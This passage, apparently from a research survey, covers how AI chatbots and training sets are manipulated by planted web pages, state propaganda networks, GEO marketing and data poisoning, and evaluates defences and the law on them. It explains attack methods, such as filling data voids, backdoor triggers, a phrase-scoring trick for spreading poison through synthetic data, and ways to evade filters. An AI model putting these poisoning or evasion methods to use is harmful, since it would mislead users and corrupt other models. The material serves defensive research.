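In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (2025) published an article on whether Russia was really grooming AI systems or people were "in the middle of a moral panic". Alyukov and colleagues lean towards the second view. They argue that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda sites on all kinds of questions, but all 34 citations came from questions about obscure claims. They think the chatbots found little reliable material and used what was available. They also warn that exaggerating Russia's power over AI helps propagandists justify their budgets and can reduce trust in reliable media.

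Their result is strong evidence that volume alone does not let the network displace good sources on well-known subjects. It is weaker evidence against grooming in general, because a successful campaign would probably also have most of its effect on obscure claims, where there is little other text to outweigh it. Citations also don't show whether a model's weights have changed, and changing them is part of what "grooming" usually means.

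The two explanations can both be true, because a data void explains why an assistant uses a bad page, while grooming concerns why somebody published it. Guerra and colleagues' planted pages appeared in 31% of answers because the team had deliberately created voids and filled them. Alyukov and colleagues consider whether Pravda is trying to exploit voids, but think a network doing so would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. However, copying everything takes almost no effort and covers the obscure subjects too, so the operators could benefit from voids without looking for them.

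Neither explanation fits most of the Latvian citations, which led to openly state-run media and mainly concerned well-documented topics. Data voids may explain the occasional citations of the Pravda network, but assistants cite Russian state media so often because of the choice of sources in Russian.

A controlled experiment could separate these causes on the retrieval route. Researchers would take false claims that the network has spread, give an assistant a search index that they control, and measure how often it repeats each claim under four conditions:

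| | Network's pages in the index | Network's pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable page about the claim | A | B |
| Reliable page added | C | D |

The difference A − B is the effect of the network's pages in a void, and A − C is how much a reliable page helps. If C is well above D, the network can influence answers even when good sources are available, as the strong version of the grooming theory predicts. If A is high but C is close to zero, the network's influence depends on the void. If B is also high, the assistant must be getting the claim from other sites or from its training.

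GDI tried something like the comparison between A and B by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet about the same number of answers agreed with the false claim (10 of 34 with the list and 13 of 34 without it). Perhaps other sites carried the same claims, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect from the list.

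To test whether the Pravda network influences models through their training data, researchers could train two copies of a small open model on the same data, adding the network's articles to one and ordinary news on the same subjects to the other. They could then ask both models, without web search, about claims that only the network had spread. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, but they could compare claims the network published shortly before the model's training data ends with similar claims it published shortly afterwards. The model can't have learned the later claims in training, so if it confirmed the earlier ones more often without searching, that would suggest it had learned from Russian material. To attribute the effect to the Pravda network, researchers would also have to exclude claims that RT or TASS had published. Nobody appears to have published any of these tests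 at a useful scale.

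## Detecting and filtering manipulated data

Developers can look for manipulated text before they train a model, and AI search services can look for it before a model writes an answer. Copied articles are the easiest to find, because software can compare them. Original, fluent promotion is much harder to find, because honest writers use the same words and kinds of evidence. Altered images can be easier to spot than promotional text, because Nightshade adds regular patterns that a program like LightShed can recognise, while promotional text has no such patterns.

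### Removing copies

Most developers delete exact copies and near-copies from their training data. A common method for near-copies, MinHash, splits each document into short overlapping sequences of words. The similarity *J* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. MinHash turns each document into a list of numbers, in such a way that two documents have the same number at any one position with probability *J*. The software divides the list into *b* groups of *r* numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if every number in at least one group matches:

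P(match) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 14 groups of eight numbers, the chance of a match is almost 100% when *J* is 0.9, 77% when it is 0.75 and 5% when it is 0.5.

Deduplication based on shared word sequences works well against the Pravda network's many copies and against lightly edited versions of Wikipedia, but not against translations, which share almost no word sequences with the original. A marketer can avoid it by having a language model write each post from scratch. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication did not affect whether their planted comments survived, presumably because each comment was a small part of a different page.

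The results of deduplication also depend on which documents are compared. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese model, removed duplicates from Common Crawl separately within each snapshot of the web, so an article that stays online can enter the training set once per snapshot.

### Blocking sources

Developers also block listed websites. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes blocking known malicious domains. Such lists are useful against suppliers who stay at known addresses, such as the Pravda network or the operators of publicly announced crawler traps. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three addresses disclosed on Reddit, and a developer could remove all of them with three rules.

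A blocklist of websites misses text that has been copied to other sites. A blocklist of known government and news sites, for example, would have missed 88% of the documents in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media text. Blocklists also miss comments on respectable websites and fake institutes that nobody has exposed yet.

Blocking state media removes a much larger share of the text in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied 1.0% of Russian pages but 17.8% of Uyghur pages. If a developer keeps those pages, however, the model may learn the government's account of events along with the language.

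### Scoring quality

Quality filters are meant to keep pages that resemble good writing. In the planted-comment experiment, 28.8% of pages passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The classifier, the only one of the three stages that judges quality directly, therefore removed the smallest share of the pages that reached it.

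Developers often build such a classifier by having a large language model score a sample of documents and training a smaller model to imitate the scores. The Portuguese team did this with 700,000 documents. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a Polish model whose developers instead trained a classifier on 2,520 documents that people had labelled as high or low quality, using statistics about characters, words and sentences. Neither approach checks whether a document is true. These classifiers should catch much of the nonsense from a crawler trap, but a well-written article from a fake think tank will probably pass.

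Some suppliers may even benefit from quality filters. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) questions whether "educational" scores measure more than an encyclopedic style. If they don't, they would favour anyone who imitates Wikipedia. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 documents containing benchmark test questions in a large collection and ranked everything with four classifiers. The classifiers that selected the most efficient training data also tended to rank those documents higher. A supplier who wrote propaganda as exam questions might gain the same advantage, though the experiment did not test this.

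### Looking for anomalies

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary text in a collection looks like and flags text that differs. It should be good at finding the random tokens used to train a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but it is poorly suited to finding promotional text, which marketers and states try to make look ordinary.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a fine-tuning set in which about 2% of examples were poisoned but read like normal questions and answers about the subject. The researchers set the detectors to flag the most unusual 2% of the data, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. Random flagging would have caught about 2% of them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model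 misbehave.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a collection of ten million documents, the results would be:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 |

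Of the 10,989 alarms, 990 are correct, which is 9%. In general, if a share *b* of documents is poisoned, the filter catches a share *r* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean documents, then

P(poisoned, if flagged) = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If the poison were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct.

The false alarms matter little to a developer who only wants clean training data, because discarding every flagged document would remove 99% of the poison and only 0.1% of the clean text. They matter much more if staff have to check each alarm, or if a company uses alarms to accuse or penalise a publisher.

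The poisoned documents that the filter misses may be the bigger problem. If 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor, an attacker has to get 25,000 to this filter for 250 to pass, which makes the attack much more work but still possible.

False alarms also harm some groups more than others. The language filter in the JoyAI pipeline, for example, removes all text that isn't in English or Chinese. Developers who want to include a smaller language have less text to spare and may have few people who can check what a filter removed. Small businesses face a similar risk, because a shop's honest description of its products can look like promotion. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that strict filters may penalise small publishers, while loose ones favour whoever can publish the most.

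### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

If a trained model misbehaves, its developer can try to find the examples responsible. A simple method compares two directions in which training can move the model's weights:

score(example) = g(example) · g(bad output)

Here *g* is the direction in which training on a piece of text would move the weights, and the dot means multiplying the two directions component by component and adding the results. A high score means learning the example made the bad output more likely. Calculating this for billions of documents takes a lot of computation, so some methods first narrow the search.

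*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which concerns coding assistants that suggest malicious code, describes two methods for tracing bad output to poisoned files. PoiF groups training files by their estimated influence and rules out groups unconnected to the bad output. RAGForensics retrieves files that might be responsible, has a language model judge whether each one is poisoned, then repeats the search without the files the model flagged.

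Researchers usually test tracing on datasets they have poisoned themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that real training sets have no record of which examples caused a fault, so nobody could check whether the method had found them. Tracing is therefore most convincing for backdoors and other faults caused by a small, distinctive group of examples. If a model prefers one car brand because of thousands of posts, some paid for and some sincere, a tracing method may find the posts but can't separate the paid ones from the sincere ones.

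Clean data may also be part of the cause. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a model began answering in German when a prompt mentioned Michael, but only after the researchers added clean number lists to the poisoned ones. A tracing method might reasonably flag the clean lists, because removing them would also have stopped the behaviour.

### Testing the trained model

Developers can also test for manipulation directly if they know what to look for. To detect a planted preference, Graf and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences that were identical except that two company names were swapped, and measured which version each model rated as more likely. They already knew which companies to compare, but a developer who wanted to check every pairing among 1,000 brands would have to test 499,500 pairs and then decide whether each preference came from manipulation or from a better product.

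Manipulation by states is easier to test for than manipulation by marketers, because states' main claims are public. Testers can ask a model about disputed territories or wars and compare its answers across languages. Backdoors are harder to detect because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks don't replace targeted tests, since models trained on vaccine misinformation scored as well on medical exams as models trained on clean data.

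### Choosing sources in AI search

An AI search service has some advantages over a developer preparing training data. It only has to check the few pages retrieved for each question, and it can correct a mistake without retraining the model. But it has to decide within seconds whether to trust those pages, and one bad page can make up a large part of what the model reads.

Services can give more weight to reliable publishers, which would help against new websites. But Guerra and colleagues were most successful when they planted pages on an established site, and a rule favouring older sites would have promoted those pages. The search step can also work against such rules. In a test collection from *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), high-quality documents made up 60% of the collection but only 6% of what the search retrieved, because simple, confident writing matched the questions better.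 Filtering the retrieved documents by source made little difference to the answers, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might use the better evidence more effectively.

A service can also limit the influence of any one page by requiring agreement between sources. It can have the model answer separately from each page and then combine the answers. If four genuine pages contradict one planted page, the planted claim is outvoted. This fails in a data void, where every page may come from the same supplier. The nine articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol appeared on nine platforms and would have looked like nine sources in agreement. A service therefore has to check whether sources are independent, for example by looking for shared wording, owners or publication dates.

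*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) describes three common ways a service responds to a page it suspects: keeping the page but lowering its rank and warning the model, rejecting the page, or deleting typical promotional phrases such as "expert-curated". A supplier can get around the phrase deletion by using other words.

### Demoting optimised pages

GEO Defender, a defence published in September 2026, lowers the rank of suspect pages and gives the model advice. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* on questions with ten candidate pages each. For each question, they rewrote one page with one of seven GEO methods to make it more attractive to AI systems without changing its facts. A reranker then chose five pages, and a model wrote the answer.

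GEO Defender changes both steps. The researchers trained the reranker to rank the original page and other honest pages above the rewritten version. They also gave the answering model written rules about suspicious sources, which another model had refined by comparing successful and failed defences. The table shows average results across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages, compared with answers without an attack |
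|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The filter for improbable text was useless because the rewritten pages were fluent. The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 use fewer rewritten pages, but also noticeably fewer pages that had not been rewritten.

The result is impressive but may be unfair, since the rewritten pages contained nothing false. An average page among ten would reach the top five half the time, so the original version would probably have appeared in well over 6% of answers. GEO Defender may therefore rank a rewritten page lower than it would have ranked the original. If so, a shop owner who had only tidied up a product page could be penalized in the same way.

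### Filtering false claims

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) avoids this problem by rewriting each target page twice. One version is optimised but accurate, and the other also contains a false claim backed by invented authorities. A good filter should block only the second version. The benchmark has 247 questions, and each answer draws on the rewritten page and four ordinary ones.

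Without a defence, the attack succeeded 55.7% of the time, counting a hedged or contradicted false claim as half a success. Two general safety filters, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3, lowered this by 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points, and the first change was not statistically significant. These filters look for harmful or forbidden content and are not designed to catch a false claim in a polite article. Nvidia's NeMo tool has the model check whether its answer agrees with the retrieved pages, which helps little when the error came from one of those pages. With one model, the tool refused 12 clean questions and only eight attacked ones.

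The researchers also trained a small filter on pairs of accurate and false rewrites. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 29.2%, blocked just over 2% of passages when no page contained a false claim, and left the quality of answers almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that filters need training on the specific problem. But many attacks still succeeded, and the benchmark had only one false page per question.

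Zheng and colleagues also warn that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict it. With one model, Granite Guardian made results worse on 74 questions and better on 57. The danger is real in principle, but these results are weak evidence for it. The filter removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages, too few to explain 131 changed results, so most of the changes were probably random.

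### Detecting sales arguments

In product search, a platform can look for text written to persuade rather than describe. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score product listings and web passages for five persuasive techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals and stories that lead to a recommendation. The platform moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that a seller can appeal. Several members of the team had also worked on CORE, the method that revises promotional text until a product ranks first.

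At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, detection depended strongly on the kind of text:

| Added or rewritten text | Detected |
|---|---|
| CORE, in the style of a product review | 100% |
| CORE, as step-by-step reasoning about a product | 97.5% |
| CORE, in the style of a review, on informational web pages | 77.1% |
| CORE, as reasoning, on informational web pages | 50.0% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
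| Invented references | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| A list of every conceivable use of the product | 0.8% |

SCI-Defense detects elaborate sales arguments very well but misses a plain false number. It also harms honest sellers less than changing every listing does. In a smaller test, it pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the first three results, while paraphrasing or shortening every listing pushed out at least 4%. A 1.2% error rate would still affect 12,000 honest listings in a catalogue of a million, so the right to appeal is important.

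### GEOFlagBench

Other researchers have tried to detect optimisation itself, whether or not the page is misleading. For *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built GEOFlagBench, a collection of 3,200 pages about health, finance, technology and travel. It contains 1,200 ordinary pages and 2,000 that they optimised with eight kinds of method. The ordinary pages are split equally between human-written pages, human-written pages with AI corrections to the language, and AI-written pages.

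Many existing detectors were partly detecting AI writing. The table shows three detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of optimised pages found with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and a detector that flagged every page would score 0.770. The last two columns show false-alarm rates, calculated from the published accuracy figures for each group.

| Detector | F1 | Ordinary AI-written pages flagged | Ordinary human-written pages flagged |
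|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.880 | 62% | 7% |
| Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector | 0.876 | 81% | 4% |
| New detector by Chu and colleagues | 0.944 | about 11% | under 1% |

The new detector was trained on pairs of pages so that its score would rise when a page was optimised and stay the same when an AI system had only corrected the language. In a second test, it found 250 of 281 optimised pages (89%) and wrongly flagged three of 281 ordinary ones. The ordinary pages all dated from before October 2022, so nearly all were probably written by humans, and the detector makes the fewest mistakes on human-written pages.

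False alarms on AI-written pages could inflate the team's estimate of how common GEO is. They ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for real users' questions, and it flagged 8.9%. It flagged 16.4% of pages whose publishers gave a modification date in 2026, compared with 7.0% for 2024. If half of all ordinary pages were AI-written, the detector would wrongly flag about 6% of ordinary pages, which would account for most of the 8.9%. The apparent rise since 2024 could also partly reflect the spread of AI writing. Chu and colleagues call their figures estimates and advise against using the detector to block pages automatically.

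### Suppliers who adapt

A supplier who knows how a filter works can change the text to avoid it. None of these four defences has faced a full test against such a supplier, but each team tried something close to one:

| Defence | Change in the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GEO Defender | Four GEO methods absent from its training | Still effective, with more variation for two of them |
| Filter by Zheng and colleagues | New instructions for writing the false page | Cut successful attacks by 32%, down from 47% |
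| SCI-Defense | Sales arguments cut to the length of honest listings | Lowered success only from 17.5–19% to 15–19% |
| Detector by Chu and colleagues | Human editing and deliberately subtle optimisation included in the benchmark | Higher overall accuracy, but the team says both remain harder to detect |

Evading a filter can also make an attack weaker. The shortened sales arguments got past SCI-Defense, but they put the product in the top three less than 20% of the time, compared with 51% for the full versions. A platform may accept that result, because forcing suppliers to use weaker text partly achieves the filter's purpose. But in the comparison by Nimase and colleagues, a language-model judge set to a fixed false-alarm rate missed many edits that had raised an item's rank.

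A platform can also try to make manipulation unprofitable without detecting it. Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, who work for a GEO company, propose a quality score for pages that gives diminishing rewards. They rate features such as the use of statistics from 0 to 100 and transform each rating *u*:

g(u) = 100 × √(u/100)

Raising a rating from 25 to 100 only doubles its value, from 50 to 100. In tests on 500 pages, exaggerating the features that the score rewards raised it by at most six points. However, ordinary spam checks were better at detecting manipulated pages, and new kinds of attack evaded the score, so Bajemon and Rochet recommend using the score together with spam checks.

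They also retested three of the best methods from the original GEO experiment (adding quotations, statistics and references) on ten current model families. None increased citations. If that holds for commercial search, a filter aimed at these edits would mostly penalise harmless edits.

### Exclusion lists and warnings

To counter state propaganda, GDI proposes that AI services exclude from their searches any site on a regularly updated list of those that investigators have linked to hostile states. It calls this a partial solution. In GDI's small test on Claude, such a list kept the sites out of the search results but did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the false claims.

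Someone also has to decide which sites belong on a list. That is fairly easy for the Pravda network, which publishes no reporting of its own. It is harder for openly state-run outlets, which an assistant can reasonably cite for a government's own position. Labeling these outlets as state-owned seems better than excluding them.

GDI accepts that an assistant may cite such a source if it names the source and puts the claim in context. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the contested claims it repeated, compared with 20% for Mistral. The gap suggests that some developers could improve their warnings considerably without removing any pages from the index.

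Companies' public statements reveal little about how well their defences work. The JoyAI report lists the filters its developers used but not how much manipulated text they caught. OpenAI has closed accounts used by Russian and Iranian operations, but closing them doesn't remove the articles those operations had already published. Google's claim that its AI summaries are "99% spam-free" isn't a detection rate, because it doesn't show how much spam there was to catch.

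## What manipulation means for future training data, law and disclosure

A page that a marketer writes for this year's AI search can also end up in next year's training data. An assistant cites the page, somebody repeats the answer on another site, and a crawler saves both pages. A later model trains on the copies and may generate training text for its successor. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have traced one planted claim through all of them.

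### From an AI answer to a training set

| Step | Best evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant cites a planted page | Tests with invented facts on the live web | Measured |
| Other sites repeat the claim | The hot-dog ranking, and 919 sites that linked to the Pravda network | Documented, but nobody has counted how often an AI answer was the cause |
| A crawler saves the copies | About 40,000 articles from one Pravda site in Common Crawl | Measured |
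| A new model learns the claim | Laboratory poisoning, and state media text that commercial models had memorised | Inferred for pages written for AI search |
| The model passes the claim on in training text that it writes | Laboratory experiments | Measured, with mixed results |

Reputable websites can carry a claim through the second step. After the Chinese broadcaster CCTV showed chatbots recommending a nonexistent wristband, an entry titled *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) appeared in the OECD's public database of AI incidents. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", describes marketing firms poisoning "AI training data". But the wristband appeared in answers within hours, which suggests that the chatbots retrieved the claim from the web rather than learning it in training. An academic paper on GEO has since cited the entry without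 repeating the mistake. A crawler collecting future training data may find this AI-generated error on the OECD's website.

Whether the cycle amplifies a claim depends on how many new pages each existing page produces. Suppose that each page repeating a claim leads, through AI answers, to *R* further pages on average. Starting from *n* pages, the total is

n + nR + nR² + … = n / (1 − R)

as long as *R* is below 1. The 13 posts that the Fudan researchers bought for $14 would become about 16 pages if *R* were 0.2, and 130 if it were 0.9. At 1 or above, the number would keep growing. Nobody has measured *R*. It is probably small for most products, because few people write a web page about a chatbot's answer, but automated sites that publish such answers could raise it.

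Developers can't easily break the cycle by filtering out machine-written pages. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) calls this impractical because synthetic text is hard to identify, and warns that early biases may persist or grow as models train on each other's output. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) describes a related problem in search, where fluent, mass-produced marketing text can pass as authoritative evidence even if nobody is attacking a particular system.

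Deleting a manipulated page may not immediately remove its content from AI answers. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) changed test pages on their own servers and found that answers could reflect the old version for between 30 minutes and a day or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered some users from copies fetched for other users. The experiment tested search, so it doesn't show that these copies enter training data.

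### Text written by models for models

Many developers now train partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Some of this text paraphrases web pages, and in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of the planted claims survived the paraphrasing. Other synthetic data consists of a model's answers to a list of prompts, and this kind seems to carry over much less poison.

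Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned models, had them answer ordinary prompts and searched the answers. Fewer than 0.1% contained the poison. A model trained to praise Donald Trump, for instance, does so only when a prompt is about him. The team examined 4.3 million prompts from three public collections, and at most 0.24% of any collection touched on the poisoned subject. As a rough rule,

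share of poisoned answers = share of prompts on the subject × share of those answers that carry the poison

The supplier controls only the second factor, so adding more poison can't raise the result above the first.

Liang and colleagues conclude that later models are unlikely to be affected. That is convincing for a backdoor, because a developer's prompts won't contain the secret trigger, but less so for a planted preference. Even 0.1% of 939,343 prompts yields more than 900 answers, all on one subject. If they all lean the same way, the new model's training data may contain little honest text on that subject to counteract them.

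The team also designed a version of the attack that does spread. It hides the planted text inside training examples on unrelated subjects, after phrases that are common but have no usual continuation. The attacker scores each phrase by

log N(phrase) − log N(phrase with its most common continuation)

where *N* is the number of occurrences. If a phrase occurs 10,000 times and its most common continuation 100 times, the score is 4.6. If the same words follow it 9,000 times, the score is only 0.1, because the model has already learned what comes next. The poison then turned up in answers to unrelated prompts, and models trained on those answers became about as badly poisoned as the first one. A web publisher would find this hard to do, since the attack changes examples in a fine-tuning set. Spammers who mention a brand in posts on every subject come closest.

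A developer can't rely on reading synthetic text to find a bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a biased model write stories and code, filtered the results, and fine-tuned unbiased models on them. The text looked harmless, but the fine-tuned models picked up the targeted social bias while largely keeping their general abilities.

### Where developers can get cleaner data

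Developers' published reports, such as those on JoyAI and TildeOpen, mostly describe filtered web crawls. Each alternative makes developers depend less on strangers' web pages but more on someone else.

| Option | Protection | Main cost | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or commissioned text | A known supplier, bound by a contract | Fees, and far less text | Publishers and contractors |
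| Old snapshots of the web | Nothing from later campaigns | No recent knowledge | Archives, and web search for anything new |
| Provenance records | Quick removal once somebody exposes a source | Record-keeping for billions of pages | Honest labels from publishers and platforms |
| More weight on known publishers | Less influence for unknown sites | Fewer small and local sources | Editors' standards and owners' interests |
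| Synthetic text | Control over subjects and style | Computing, and less variety | The model that writes the text |

Licensing can't replace the web crawl. A newspaper that published 100 articles of 1,000 tokens every day for 50 years would have an archive of

100 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.8 billion tokens

or 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token training set. That is as much text as the upper estimate for one year of the Pravda network. Licences are also expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

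A contract gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make a publisher neutral. Many news sites publish articles that advertisers pay for, and a state broadcaster might license its archive for free. Developers may also filter licensed text less than crawled text. Commissioned writers can paste in a chatbot's answers, reintroducing the material the developer was paying to avoid.

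Old snapshots work well against recent campaigns. A developer who used no crawl after November 2024 would have avoided nearly all the articles that Common Crawl later saved from the English-language Pravda site. The older crawls would still contain years of articles from RT. A model trained on them would also have to search the web for anything recent, which would expose it to planted pages again.

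Provenance records show where a document came from, when a crawler saved it and perhaps how it was made. China requires labels on AI-generated content, and in April 2026 its regulators punished three platforms for failing to comply, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). A developer can't learn from such a label whether the text is true or who paid for it. Records are most useful after a source such as a fake institute is exposed, because a developer can then find everything that came from it and remove it before training the next model.

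The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. Mondaq's *ICYMI* (2026) describes a US bill, the CLEAR Act, that would require training-data disclosure for generative models already on the market. Outsiders could use this information to check whether the training data included propaganda sites, but marketers could also use it to decide where to publish.

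Giving known publishers more weight would change some answers substantially. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that around 30% of citations in AI answers to political questions lead to content posted by users. Excluding all such content would remove expert forum posts along with planted ones. Known publishers also make mistakes. The Atlantic and Forbes, for example, have linked to Pravda articles. Some AI companies also own publishing platforms. Doubao already cites its owner's sites unusually often, so a rule favouring "trusted" platforms could also favour the company's own business.

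Synthetic text creates perhaps the least visible dependence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic datasets are usually too large to audit fully, and that the risk grows when the text is generated by another company's model and that company doesn't disclose its training data. Models also tend to reproduce majority views, so unusual perspectives become rarer with each round of training on synthetic text.

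### The law on altered pictures and crawler traps

No court appears to have ruled on whether poisoning an AI model's training data is unlawful in itself. In *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (2026), a set of slides from Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, Schoettner describes the legal position as "not much information".

Artists who alter their own pictures probably face the least legal risk, since nobody has a general right to receive an unaltered copy. In the EU, rights holders can also reserve their online work from commercial text and data mining in a machine-readable way. A developer who ignored such a reservation would have a weak case for complaining about the work it took. Nightshade carries more legal risk than Glaze because it is designed to damage a model. On Canadian law, Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* raises the possibility that distorted output could harm a developer's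 reputation, but answers that AI models lack the skill and judgment that copyright protection requires.

Site owners who serve harmful text to crawlers face a more serious question under computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could cite Poison Fountain's statement of its aims as evidence of intent. The defence could answer that the developer's crawler requested the page and that the site owner never entered the developer's computers. The prosecutor would also have to connect one site's pages to a measurable fault in a model trained on billions of other pages.

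Hidden instructions in a page may be easier to prosecute than false text, because they are written for a particular kind of software and can take effect immediately. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney) examines several kinds of such instructions under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. UK law also covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation, and how it applies to hidden instructions is similarly open to argument.

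A warning in robots.txt should help a site owner's defence, but not every visitor reads it. In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, Anthropic's search fetcher had read the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and neither did any traffic the team could attribute to xAI. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a person's question prompted the visit. A trap that robots.txt warns about could therefore still mislead an ordinary user who asks a chatbot about the site.

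Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to have measures where appropriate to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The article doesn't make poisoning an offence, and most ordinary chatbot use doesn't count as high-risk.

### The law on paid promotion

Advertising law applies to much of what GEO vendors do, though most of it predates chatbots. In the United States, advertisers must make clear when content is paid for, and a 2024 federal rule bans buying and selling fake consumer reviews. EU law bans articles that promote a product without making clear that the trader paid for them. But these rules mostly concern what a reader sees on the page. It isn't settled whether a disclosure on the original page is enough when an assistant repeats the praise without it.

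China has gone furthest in applying such rules to GEO. In October 2026, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small vendor 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), according to *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026) on the technology site IT之家. The vendor had tested AI models to learn which content they were more likely to use, invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. In June, a Beijing regulator had fined a vendor the same amount. That vendor had made up figures about itself, including a 49% market share.

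Chinese courts have reached similar conclusions about mass-produced reviews. One model case selected by China's Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) was a dispute between two makers of inventory software. One had used AI to write articles about competitors' products, with links to its own. *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (央视网, 2026) puts the number of articles in the tens of thousands. The trial court in Wuxi found that the articles had diverted customers and caused "data pollution", and ruled that this was unfair competition. The articles targeted ordinary search engines, so the case is only indirect authority on AI answers. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) describes a Hangzhou case in which two AI providers had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over mass-produced fake endorsements.

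These penalties are unlikely to deter much. The Wuxi defendant had to pay 3,000 yuan, about $440. A fine of 50,000 yuan equals what some vendors reportedly charge one listed company for a quarter. 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), found that the trade had continued after CCTV exposed it in March, and that some vendors now sell "source management" instead of influence over answers. However, China's revised competition law allows higher maximum fines for serious violations, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk explains in *What constitutes unfair competition behavior* (2026).

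Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argued in the business newspaper Yicai in October 2026 that an invented ranking can be false advertising even if no AI system cites it and no customer is fooled. Regulators would need more evidence to prove a separate charge, that a vendor disrupted an AI service, because a service that cites something false may still be working normally. For that charge, the scholars want repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor published, since one answer proves little. The hardest cases involve claims that are each roughly true but together mislead.

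### State media and the services that quote them

EU sanctions forbid operators to broadcast, or help others broadcast, content from listed Russian outlets such as RT. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France in 2022. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot breaks the ban by summarising an RT article, or a developer by training on one. The question is harder when a Pravda article repeats RT's text, because the named publisher isn't the listed outlet. US law relies more on disclosure, so agents of foreign governments must register and label their material, as Piro does for the Hanover Institute.

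Courts may also hold the AI service responsible for its answer. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google over AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google contests the decision. If other courts rule the same way, AI companies will have more reason to check their sources. But Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects cautious services to stop naming businesses when they find ambiguous information about them. That would probably hurt small firms most.

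The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy on manipulation by AI companies themselves. Under the 1 July proposal, a company that distorts a system's output to serve undisclosed aims may be acting deceptively (Holland & Knight, 2026). PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the policy covers deliberate design choices but not ordinary errors. It therefore seems not to cover an assistant whose output was distorted by a planted page.

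### Labels, audits and a way to challenge an answer

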